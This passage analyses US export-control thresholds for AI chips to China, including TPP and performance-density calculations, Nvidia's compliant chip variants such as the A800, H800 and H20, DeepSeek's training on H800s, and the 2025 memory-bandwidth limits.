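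Because 3A090 applied only to chips that met both conditions, a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either threshold. In the same document, BIS added a lower-level entry, 3A991.p, for chips that need a license only for a few destinations under antiterrorism controls. That entry covered any chip with 8 trillion operations per second *or* 150 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. If 3A090 had also used "or", Nvidia would have had to reduce both figures to sell a version of the A100 in China without a license. But the rule would then also have covered consumer chips with fast arithmetic but slow links.

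### How to calculate Total Processing Performance

The 2022 rule called its arithmetic measure "bits x TOPS", where TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. BIS gave it the name Total Processing Performance (TPP) in 2023. The basic calculation is:

TPP = TOPS × bit length

The rule's example is a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases.

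The example shows why the formula includes bit length. AI chips can often perform about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so a simple count of operations would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. If the limit counted only 16-bit operations, designers could avoid it by building a chip solely for 8-bit work, which would get a rating of zero. Multiplying the number of operations by bit length gives roughly the same rating at either length. TPP adjusts for length more strongly than the MTOPS formula did, counting a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one instead of half.

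Under the rule's technical notes, if a chip can work with numbers of several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever length gives the highest result. The rate is the theoretical maximum with all parts of the chip working at once, and BIS assumes it to be the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, which lets the manufacturer advertise a higher "sparse" rate, but the exporter uses the ordinary "dense" rate. Chips that calculate with analog signals have no obvious bit length, so the rule multiplies their operations by 8.

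The table applies these rules to the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia sells for multi-chip servers, using its published peak rates.

| Chip and type of number | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 8-bit | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| A100, 64-bit | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
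| H100, 64-bit | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The A100's TPP is thus 4,992, only 4 percent above the threshold, and the H100's is 15,832, more than three times as high as the threshold. The A100's links to other Nvidia chips run at 600 gigabytes per second and the H100's at 900, so both chips also met the second condition.

The 2022 rule defined an operation's bit length as the highest bit length of any input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reader might count the whole operation as 32-bit and double the A100's rating. The example of 300 trillion 16-bit operations suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not intend this. Exporters also complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote the notes in October 2023, working with the advisory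 committee that had developed APP.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia knew the general form of the test before BIS published it. In late August 2022, Nvidia and AMD disclosed that they needed licenses to sell their best data center chips to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement would also cover future chips that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. It estimated that it could lose about $400 million in sales in a single quarter.

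Nvidia responded with the A800. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022), published by Reuters in November, reported that Chinese computer sellers were already advertising products with the chip. A distributor's website listed its chip-to-chip speed as 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter, so production began before the rule came out or within weeks afterward.

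HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* cited reports that the A800's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly so. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* listed three versions of the A800, with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory.

Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second statement mattered legally because the rule covered chips that had 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth or could be programmed to have it. A software limit that a customer could undo would not have exempted the chip.

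The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. According to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, the cloud computing units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it. Nvidia would not say how it differed from the H100, but a source in China's chip industry told Reuters that its link speed was about half the H100's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* inferred a speed of 300 gigabytes per second, which was too low. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which used the chip, later gave the speed as 400, compared with 900 for the H100.

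| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | License needed for China, October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

The rule counted a chip's connection to the server's main processor as well as its links to other chips, which left Nvidia less room to make those links faster. The processor connection added 64 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 128 for the H800, bringing their totals to 464 and 528. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had chosen 400 gigabytes per second for the A800's links to leave room for a 500-gigabyte model the following year. An A800 with 500-gigabyte links would still have passed, but an H800 with them would have reached 628 and needed a license.

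The H800 also had lower 64-bit performance than the H100. This makes little difference to AI, and Nvidia may have lowered it because of another part of the rule, which required exporters to get a license to supply many kinds of chips for a "supercomputer" in China. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains that a supercomputer meant a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits in up to 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second.) About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure.

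The rule put no ceiling on a chip's TPP as long as its links stayed below 600 gigabytes per second. A Chinese company could therefore buy the H800 without a license but needed one to buy an A100, even though the H800 had more than three times the A100's rated arithmetic performance. Nvidia could have kept releasing faster chips for China each year as long as it held their link speed constant. The growing gap that Allen described would then have been in bandwidth, not arithmetic.

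### What slower links cost a user

The delay from slower links depends on how long chips spend waiting for one another. Suppose each training step takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic, followed by 10 milliseconds of data exchange at the H100's 900 gigabytes per second. At 400 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 22.5 milliseconds, so the step takes 122.5 milliseconds instead of 110, about 11 percent longer. But if programmers can have the chips exchange one batch of data while they calculate with another, the exchange fits within the 100 milliseconds at either speed, and the slower links add almost no time.

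DeepSeek took the second route with V3, a language model it released in December 2024. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the company's account of designing the model around its hardware, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The full training took 2.788 million chip hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran continuously. During training, the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text.

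V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. The design reduces arithmetic but requires more communication between chips, because the experts are on different chips and the system has to send each token to the right ones.

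DeepSeek reduced the delays in several ways:

- It overlapped calculation and communication with a scheduling method called DualPipe. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the method feeds data into the chain of chips from both ends and reserves part of each chip for communication, which hides nearly all of the exchange time. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for this, about 15 percent. DualPipe also needs two copies of the model's parameters and therefore more memory, though later work found that feeding data from both ends was unnecessary.
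- It avoided splitting the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips during training. This common technique, called tensor parallelism, requires very frequent exchanges and ran inefficiently over the H800's reduced links.
- It restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which limited the traffic between servers.

The chips appear to have stayed busy. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip hours, that is about 370 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 37 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. This percentage somewhat overstates the efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. It is still respectable for a large training run, where chips never come close to their theoretical maximum.

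Export controls do not explain all of this engineering. Nvidia slowed the H800's links to other chips in the same server, but this did not affect the InfiniBand network between servers, which DeepSeek ran at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. The four-server limit and much of DualPipe dealt with that network, which was slower than the links inside a server, so a company with H100s would have had reason to do the same. The decision to avoid tensor parallelism is more clearly a consequence of the H800.

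The same caution applies to the paper's most striking numbers, which concern running a finished model. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long chips would need to exchange data for 32 tokens at a time. Over InfiniBand, the two exchanges in each layer together take about 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches, which doubles the time to 242 microseconds per layer, and the model has 61 layers. One token therefore takes at least 14.76 milliseconds, which limits output to 67 tokens per second. With a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second, a figure the researchers call purely theoretical. The gap between the two limits shows that link speed can greatly affect output speed, but the calculation compares InfiniBand with a later product, not the H800 with the H100.

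DeepSeek's figures therefore do not measure how much performance was lost to the cut, which would require a matching run on H100s. They do show that a skilled team could train a leading model on H800s by giving up some chip capacity and doing a good deal of programming. A less capable team would probably have lost more.

The 2,048 chips are also a poor guide to what DeepSeek had available. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips through its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*. By this estimate, it had 10,000 H800s, 10,000 A100s bought before the controls, and 10,000 H100s from the gray market. The rest were H20s, a later chip for China. The 2.788 million hours cover only V3's own training, not earlier experiments, for which DeepSeek may have used any of these chips.

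### A clear test or a flawed one

Nvidia said that the A800 complied with a clear test, and told Reuters that its 800 series products were "fully compliant with export control regulations". Nobody seems to have seriously disputed this. The rule allows companies to design products that fall below its threshold.

The rule was arguably also working as intended. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100 designed to avoid the restrictions, but he also called its slower links a clear downgrade for a data center with thousands of chips. Kendler had said that BIS wanted the least possible effect on commerce, and the 800 series preserved much of Nvidia's business in China. The series may also have slowed the growth of Chinese competitors, because a company that could buy an H800 had less reason to switch to a Chinese chip. CSIS cited an estimate that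 Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, and described the worry that blocking those sales would give Chinese designers the customers they needed to catch up.

The Commerce Department declined to comment on Nvidia's A800 chip in November 2022, and Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the department. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The bureau dropped interconnect bandwidth as a condition for control and added a limit based on performance density. Fortune (2023) described the 800 series as "a clever tweak" to Nvidia's flagship chips that the administration wanted to stop. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the government would "constantly monitor and adjust" as technology and security risks evolved.

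The A800 and H800 complied with the rule, as Nvidia said, but BIS was right that the rule had missed its purpose. Sullivan had asked for as large a lead as possible, and these chips had nearly the full arithmetic performance of the American versions. They would have been an acceptable result if the aim had been only to make Chinese data centers somewhat less efficient. Officials mistakenly treated fast links as essential to AI training chips. They had good reason to think that links mattered, but they do not seem to have allowed for how far customers could compensate for slower ones with better software.

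V3 came out more than a year after the rule was revised, so it did not influence that decision, but it shows how long a gap in a threshold can matter. Nvidia announced the H800 only about seven months before the October 2023 rule, yet the chips it delivered in that time stayed in China, and DeepSeek was still training on H800s the following year.

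## The October 2023 rule, performance density and the H20

On October 17, 2023, BIS released a revised AI chip rule that dropped the interconnect condition, so slower links no longer kept chips such as Nvidia's A800 and H800 below the limits. BIS also introduced performance density, a measure intended to cover smaller chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. About three weeks later, Nvidia had samples of the H20, a new chip for China that needed no license under the revised limits.

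### From fast links to many small chips

In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not directly explain why it removed the interconnect condition, though its remark about "nearly comparable" uncontrolled chips implies that slower links had not been much of an obstacle. In reply to one public comment, the bureau says it is keeping the condition, but the revised control list entry for AI chips, 3A090, does not contain it, so the reply was probably a drafting error. Link speed remains a criterion only in the lower-level entry, 3A991.p.

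Without the condition, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was controlled, including the A800 and the H800. The preamble discusses the next workaround in more detail: a company would buy "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. If a designer split an A100 into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the limit, and a buyer could get the same total arithmetic performance by buying twice as many.

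CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but that threshold alone would also have covered gaming chips and data center chips that companies no longer sold, such as Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which has a TPP of 2,000. BIS therefore combined the lower threshold with two tests, one for how densely a chip packs its computing power and one for whether its maker intends it for data centers.

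### How to calculate performance density

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its "applicable die area" in square millimeters:

Performance density = TPP / applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a circuit. The area used to calculate performance density is the total area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon's surface instead of lying flat. Manufacturers generally use these transistors in processes of 16 nanometers and below. At a November 2023 briefing described by CSET, Thea Kendler of the Commerce Department clarified that the area includes caches on a logic die but not separate stacks of memory in the same package.

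The area includes the whole logic die, even circuits that the manufacturer has switched off. It excludes logic dies with older, flat transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon.

The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of 6.04. *All In*, a report by Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) for the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that BIS set its highest density threshold, 5.92, just below this figure. The H100 has a density of 19.45 and the V100 has 2.45, so density is a rough measure of how modern a chip is.

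Cutting a chip into pieces lowers its TPP but leaves its performance density unchanged. Each half of an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496 and an area of 413 square millimeters, so its density would still be 6.04. Under the new rule, each half would need a license for export to China.

A designer can lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, which could mean adding cache, using an older non-planar process with larger transistors, or dividing the work among several dies in one package. If the half-A100's die grew by about 2 percent, to just over 422 square millimeters, its density would drop below 5.92, but that would only move it to the lower level of control. To avoid control altogether, it would need a density below 1.6 and so more than 1,560 square millimeters, nearly four times its original area.

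All of these raise the manufacturing cost. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrate this with a silicon wafer that has 20 random defects. The wafer holds about 66 dies the size of the A100's, of which 46 (70 percent) would work. For a phone processor with an eighth of the area, 97 percent would work.

The rule also limits what a designer can gain by combining small chips. According to CSET, the exporter calculates TPP and performance density at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so several small chips on one board count as a single larger chip. But a designer can still sell very small chips on separate boards. A chip with a quarter of the A100's performance would have a TPP of 1,248, which is below the rule's lowest threshold, so it would need no license at any density.

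Foundries cannot screen design files for these figures, so BIS gave them a simpler warning sign. A foundry must investigate further if a design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the logic die).

### Two levels of control

The stricter level, 3A090.a, covers a chip with either of the following:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
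- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

The lower level, 3A090.b, covers a chip with either of the following:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92

Data center chips at the stricter level require a regular license, and BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial. For those at the lower level, the exporter may use a new license exception after notifying BIS. The table shows how the conditions combine for shipments to China, with some examples.

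| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | No license | No license | No license (L2) | No license |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | No license | No license (V100, H20, L20) | Notification | License |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | No license | Notification | Notification (L40) | License (Google TPU v4) |
| 4,800 or more | License | License | License (AMD MI250) | License (A800, H800, L40S) |
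| Non-data-center chips, 4,800 or more | Notification | Notification | Notification | Notification (RTX 4090) |

The A800 and H800 have the same TPP and performance density as the A100 and H100. The L40S is a data center chip that Nvidia makes from the same die as its graphics cards. Its published rate of 733 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a TPP of 5,864 and a density of about 9.6. The A800, H800 and L40S all exceed both of the stricter thresholds.

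Google's TPU v4 shows the density test working as BIS intended. Goujon and Kleinhans give it a TPP of only 4,400 but a density of 7.81. AMD's MI250 has a higher TPP, 5,792, but a lower density, 3.76.

A chip with a die area of about 811 square millimeters, roughly the size of the largest AI dies, reaches the density threshold of 5.92 and the TPP threshold of 4,800 at the same performance level. A smaller chip reaches the density threshold first. An A100 with its performance cut by 4 percent would therefore have fallen just below both stricter thresholds, with a density of about 5.8, and moved to the notification level. BIS seems to have wanted to see such chips before they shipped, without automatically refusing them.

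The 2022 limits covered shipments to China and Macau. The 2023 rule added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

According to Goujon and Kleinhans, the restrictions on the most powerful chips took effect on October 23, 2023, more than three weeks before the rule's general effective date. Chinese buyers therefore had only six days to stockpile the chips.

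### The data center test and the notification exception

A chip counts as a data center chip if its maker designed or marketed it for use in data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and companies' lawyers look at whether the chip has features that only a data center would need, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and at how the maker advertises it. Other chips with a TPP below 4,800 are not subject to these controls, whatever their performance density. BIS wrote that this exclusion should keep the rule from covering more and more consumer chips over time.

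The test depends on how the maker designed and marketed a product, which the government can check from specifications and brochures. It does not take into account what customers will do with the product, so the result for an Nvidia gaming card is the same even if a buyer puts it into a server.

The license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, applies to data center chips at the lower level of control and to other chips at or above 4,800. An exporter using it for China needs a written purchase order and may not sell to a military buyer or for a military use. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment, and BIS reviews the notice with other agencies. On the 25th day, BIS either gives the exporter a confirmation number or denies use of the exception. One notice covers repeated shipments under the same order, and resale within China needs no notice.

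The procedure resembles the ten-day notices that Congress required for computers in 1998, which also gave officials a record of sales and a chance to object. But CSET, which calls the new procedure an "expedited license", noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would apply. A company could not tell in advance whether it could sell a chip at the notification level in China, which made a design below every threshold much more attractive.

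### A gaming card above the data center limit

The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest gaming card when the rule came out. Its published rate of about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a TPP of roughly 5,285, about 10% above the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia builds circuits for matrix arithmetic into its gaming cards, largely to sharpen images and generate extra frames. AI models use the same kind of arithmetic, so TPP counts these circuits in full.

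The card's TPP also exceeded the limit in the October 2022 rule, but that rule didn't restrict it because it exchanged data at only 64 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of the interconnect threshold. After BIS removed the interconnect condition, the data center test exempted consumer products instead, but only those with a TPP below 4,800.

Nvidia told investors in October 2023 that the new license requirements covered the RTX 4090, and the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* described the card as banned. In theory, Nvidia could have kept selling it in China by using the notification exception. But that meant a 25-day review with an unknown standard, which may have been little better than a ban for a product sold in shops.

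Nvidia redesigned the card instead. The RTX 4090 D, which it announced for China in late December 2023, has 14,592 processing cores, down from 16,384. This lowers its TPP to about 4,707, about 2 percent below the limit. Nvidia said the new card was about 5 percent slower in games.

Nvidia made a more selective cut in the next generation. The RTX 5090 D, the Chinese version released in January 2025, has as many cores and as much memory as the standard RTX 5090, but Nvidia lowered its advertised AI performance from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. Those figures are for 4-bit operations in the faster "sparse" mode, which does not count under the rule. Halving them to get the ordinary rate and multiplying by 4 for the bit length gives a TPP of about 6,704 for the RTX 5090 and 4,750 for the RTX 5090 D. The change reduced the card's rated arithmetic for AI training by 29 percent but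 had very little effect on games.

Apple's Power Mac G4 also exceeded an export threshold in 1999, and Apple had to wait for the government to raise it. Nvidia brought its first card back below the limit in about ten weeks. A chipmaker that can switch off parts of a finished design does not need a higher threshold, which makes a fixed limit on consumer products easier to tolerate. However, each new generation has to give up a larger share of its AI performance. The RTX 4090 D lost 11 percent of its TPP, and the RTX 5090 D lost 29 percent.

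### The H20

On November 6, 2023, Goujon and Kleinhans read the rule as a message to chipmakers not to bother developing high-performance chips for China, because the rules would come to cover them too. They noted that AMD had been considering Chinese versions of two of its chips before the rule cut those plans short. Three days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month.

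The H20 uses the same die as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimeters. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 296 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give the same result:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The H20 is far below the thresholds for the stricter level, with a TPP of 2,368 against 4,800 and a performance density of 2.9 against 5.92. It is much closer to the thresholds for the lower level. Because its density is above 1.6, its TPP has to stay below 2,400, and it is 1.3 percent under that limit. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its density has to stay below 3.2, and it is about 9 percent under that limit.

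The other two chips are just below different thresholds. The TPP and performance density figures come from Tom's Hardware, and dividing TPP by density gives the die area.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Closest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | About 610 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | About 297 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The size of a chip's die determines which limit constrains it. On the H20's large die, TPP reaches 2,400 before density reaches 3.2. The L20's smaller die reaches a density of 3.2 at a TPP of about 1,950, so density is the tighter limit. The L2's die is too small to keep density below 3.2 at any useful speed, so Nvidia kept its TPP under 1,600, where the density limit doesn't apply. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

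The L2 is also the kind of small, dense chip that BIS had worried about. But matching the rated performance of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model would take about 21,000 L2s, along with the servers, power and networking to run them. The remaining gap at the bottom of the rule was probably too expensive to exploit to matter much for training.

Nvidia lowered the H20's performance by disabling blocks of cores and slowing matrix arithmetic in the rest. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* cites a test result showing 78 active blocks, out of 144 on the full die. The H100 has 132, so the H20 has 41 percent fewer. The H20's TPP is 85 percent lower than the H100's, which means each active block does matrix arithmetic at only about a quarter of the rate of an H100 block. The disabled blocks still count toward the die area, so disabling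 them also lowered the performance density.

The rule did not measure memory or link speed, so Nvidia had no reason to cut them. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and can read it at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35. Its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's. The H800 had done the opposite, keeping the H100's arithmetic speed but reducing its link speed.

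Nvidia planned to launch the chip in late 2023. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported a delay to as late as March 2024 because server manufacturers were having trouble with the chip.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

Running a trained model (inference) puts different demands on a chip than training one does. A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each parameter. When serving a single user, the chip spends nearly all of its time waiting for memory.

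Consider a model with 70 billion parameters that takes up 70 gigabytes. At published peak speeds, producing one token for one user takes the following time:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic | 0.47 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second | About 57 | About 48 |

If the chip can do the arithmetic while it reads, only the reading time matters, and the H20 is 19 percent faster than the H100. That is very close to the "over 20%" advantage that Patel and colleagues reported for language model inference. They published their figure before mass production began, and it nearly equals the ratio of the two chips' memory speeds, so it may be more a calculation than a test result. *The H20 Problem*, written in 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, also gives a figure of 20 percent for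 inference.

That comparison changes when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with each user. In this example, the H20 loses its lead at about 44 simultaneous users, because its arithmetic alone then takes 20.9 milliseconds. The H100 could serve nearly 300 before its arithmetic took that long. Real systems also have to read a stored record of each user's conversation, so long conversations increase the demand on memory, which again favors the H20.

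The H20 is also slow at processing long prompts. A chip can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so its arithmetic speed limits how quickly it finishes. With the same model, a 10,000-token prompt would take at least 4.7 seconds on the H20 and about 0.7 seconds on the H100.

The 28 percent lower performance in Wccftech's headline was measured with Geekbench, a general test program. The gap is much smaller than the 85 percent difference in TPP, probably because Geekbench relies more on ordinary arithmetic than on the matrix circuits that Nvidia had slowed. The H20 performs 44 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the H100. The Geekbench result is therefore a poor guide to training or inference performance, but it shows how far a chip's TPP can differ from its speed on other work.

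For training, the H20 was much weaker than the H100, and it takes 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. The Institute for Progress reported in 2025 that three Chinese companies had ordered over 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. It described the orders as over six times the size of the world's largest computing cluster. By TPP, they were equivalent to about 195,000 H100s. That is still an enormous amount of computing power, but the number of chips overstates what the orders would have added to China's training capacity, though it is a better guide to inference capacity.

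The institute also argued that the distinction between training and inference had become less useful. Developers now use models to generate training text for other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, which is inference, and learns from the ones that succeed. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they generate more text before answering. Huawei's most advanced chip, the 910C, reportedly had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, so the H20 was considerably better than anything Chinese customers could buy at home.

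In 2023 BIS had good reason to concentrate on training, which used most of the computing power that went into a new model. But in the rule's preamble BIS also mentioned China's "development and deployment" of AI models for military purposes, and deploying a model means running inference. The rule had no measure of memory speed, which determines much of a chip's inference performance. As with link speed in 2022, BIS had regulated one part of a chip's performance, and Nvidia kept the other parts.

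### Raimondo's warning

At a defense forum in California on December 2, 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo responded to the new designs by saying that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut line in a way that let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia replied that it was talking with the government and, following the government's clear guidelines, working to offer compliant data center products to customers worldwide.

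The two statements imply different ideas of what a threshold is for. Nvidia treated the published numbers as a promise that anything below them was allowed, as it had with the A800. Raimondo treated them as the government's current estimate of which chips were dangerous, an estimate it could change as soon as a company showed it was wrong. The second view might deter a company from spending money on a design that could lose its market overnight, but it also makes a numerical rule less predictable for exporters.

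Raimondo softened her position within days. She told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, since most would go to commercial customers. But she said it could not sell the most powerful ones, which would let China train frontier models. The H20 was arguably acceptable by that standard because it had lost so much training performance.

Nvidia took the risk that Raimondo had described, and BIS did not control the H20 for more than a year. The government first required licenses for it in April 2025. By then, about a million were already in China, according to the Institute for Progress.

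### The thresholds in late 2026

The TPP and density thresholds of October 2023 still stood in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security published corrections and clarifications to the rule in April 2024 and corrected the 3A090 entry again in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its January 2026 rule on the H200 changed how officials review applications but did not amend the part of the regulations that contains the control list. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no change to the thresholds, and the new restrictions on data centers still use 3A090 to identify the chips they cover.

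How far a chip exceeds "the threshold" therefore depends on which threshold the writer means. The Institute for Progress writes that the H100 and H200 exceed the current TPP limits by almost ten times. This is true of the 1,600 limit for dense chips, but their TPP is only 3.3 times the 4,800 limit.

BIS has changed who has to show that a chip is below the thresholds. A January 2025 rule required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the stricter level, 3A090.a, and are for data centers. If the chip's designer lacks approved or authorized status, these companies can overcome the presumption only in specified ways. The November 2026 rule narrowed those ways for some designers, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

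## Memory bandwidth limits and the January 2026 rule for the H200

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 because of its memory bandwidth, which the October 2023 limits did not cover. In January 2026 the government used it again to decide which more powerful chips had a chance of approval.

### The bandwidth criteria of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

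BIS did not publish a rule. It can impose a license requirement by writing to individual companies, and the exact figures came out only because Intel passed them on to its Chinese customers, in a letter that the Financial Times reported that month. A chip needed a license if it had any of the following:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- input and output bandwidth, including links to other chips, of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
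- a total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for both together

The table applies these limits to four Nvidia products for China, using published specifications. All bandwidths are in gigabytes per second.

| Product | TPP | Memory | Input and output | Total | Over a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | Yes |
| L20 | 1,912 | 864 | 64 | 928 | No |
| RTX 5090 D | About 4,750 | 1,792 | 128 | 1,920 | Yes |
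| RTX 5090 D V2 | About 4,750 | 1,344 | 128 | 1,472 | No |

The H20's memory bandwidth was nearly three times the limit, while its link bandwidth was slightly below the limit for links. Its TPP is only 24 percent higher than that of the L20, which Nvidia designed at the same time. But TPP does not include memory bandwidth, and the H20's is 4.6 times the L20's, which is an advantage in running models.

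A chip just below the memory limit would need 50 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model, so it could produce at most 20 tokens per second for one user. The H20 can produce about 57. The limit on combined memory and input/output bandwidth also prevented a possible workaround, in which a designer would attach some of the memory through the chip's external links so that its bandwidth counted as input/output.

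### The write-down and the reversal

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter ending April 27, 2025, for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Gina Raimondo had warned chipmakers of this risk in 2023.

*英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes the license requirement as a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute between the two countries. Events in the summer of 2025 support this view. In July, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the H20 licenses, though neither the chip nor the concern about supercomputers had changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead argued that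 the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

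The licenses made little difference to sales. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025.

### Was the RTX 5090 D V2 cut to fit?

Nvidia released the RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card for China, in August 2025. It replaced the RTX 5090 D, whose AI arithmetic Nvidia had already reduced to keep its TPP below 4,800. The new card has the same number of cores and the same advertised AI performance. Nvidia reduced only the memory capacity, from 32 gigabytes to 24, and the memory bandwidth, from 1,792 gigabytes per second to 1,344.

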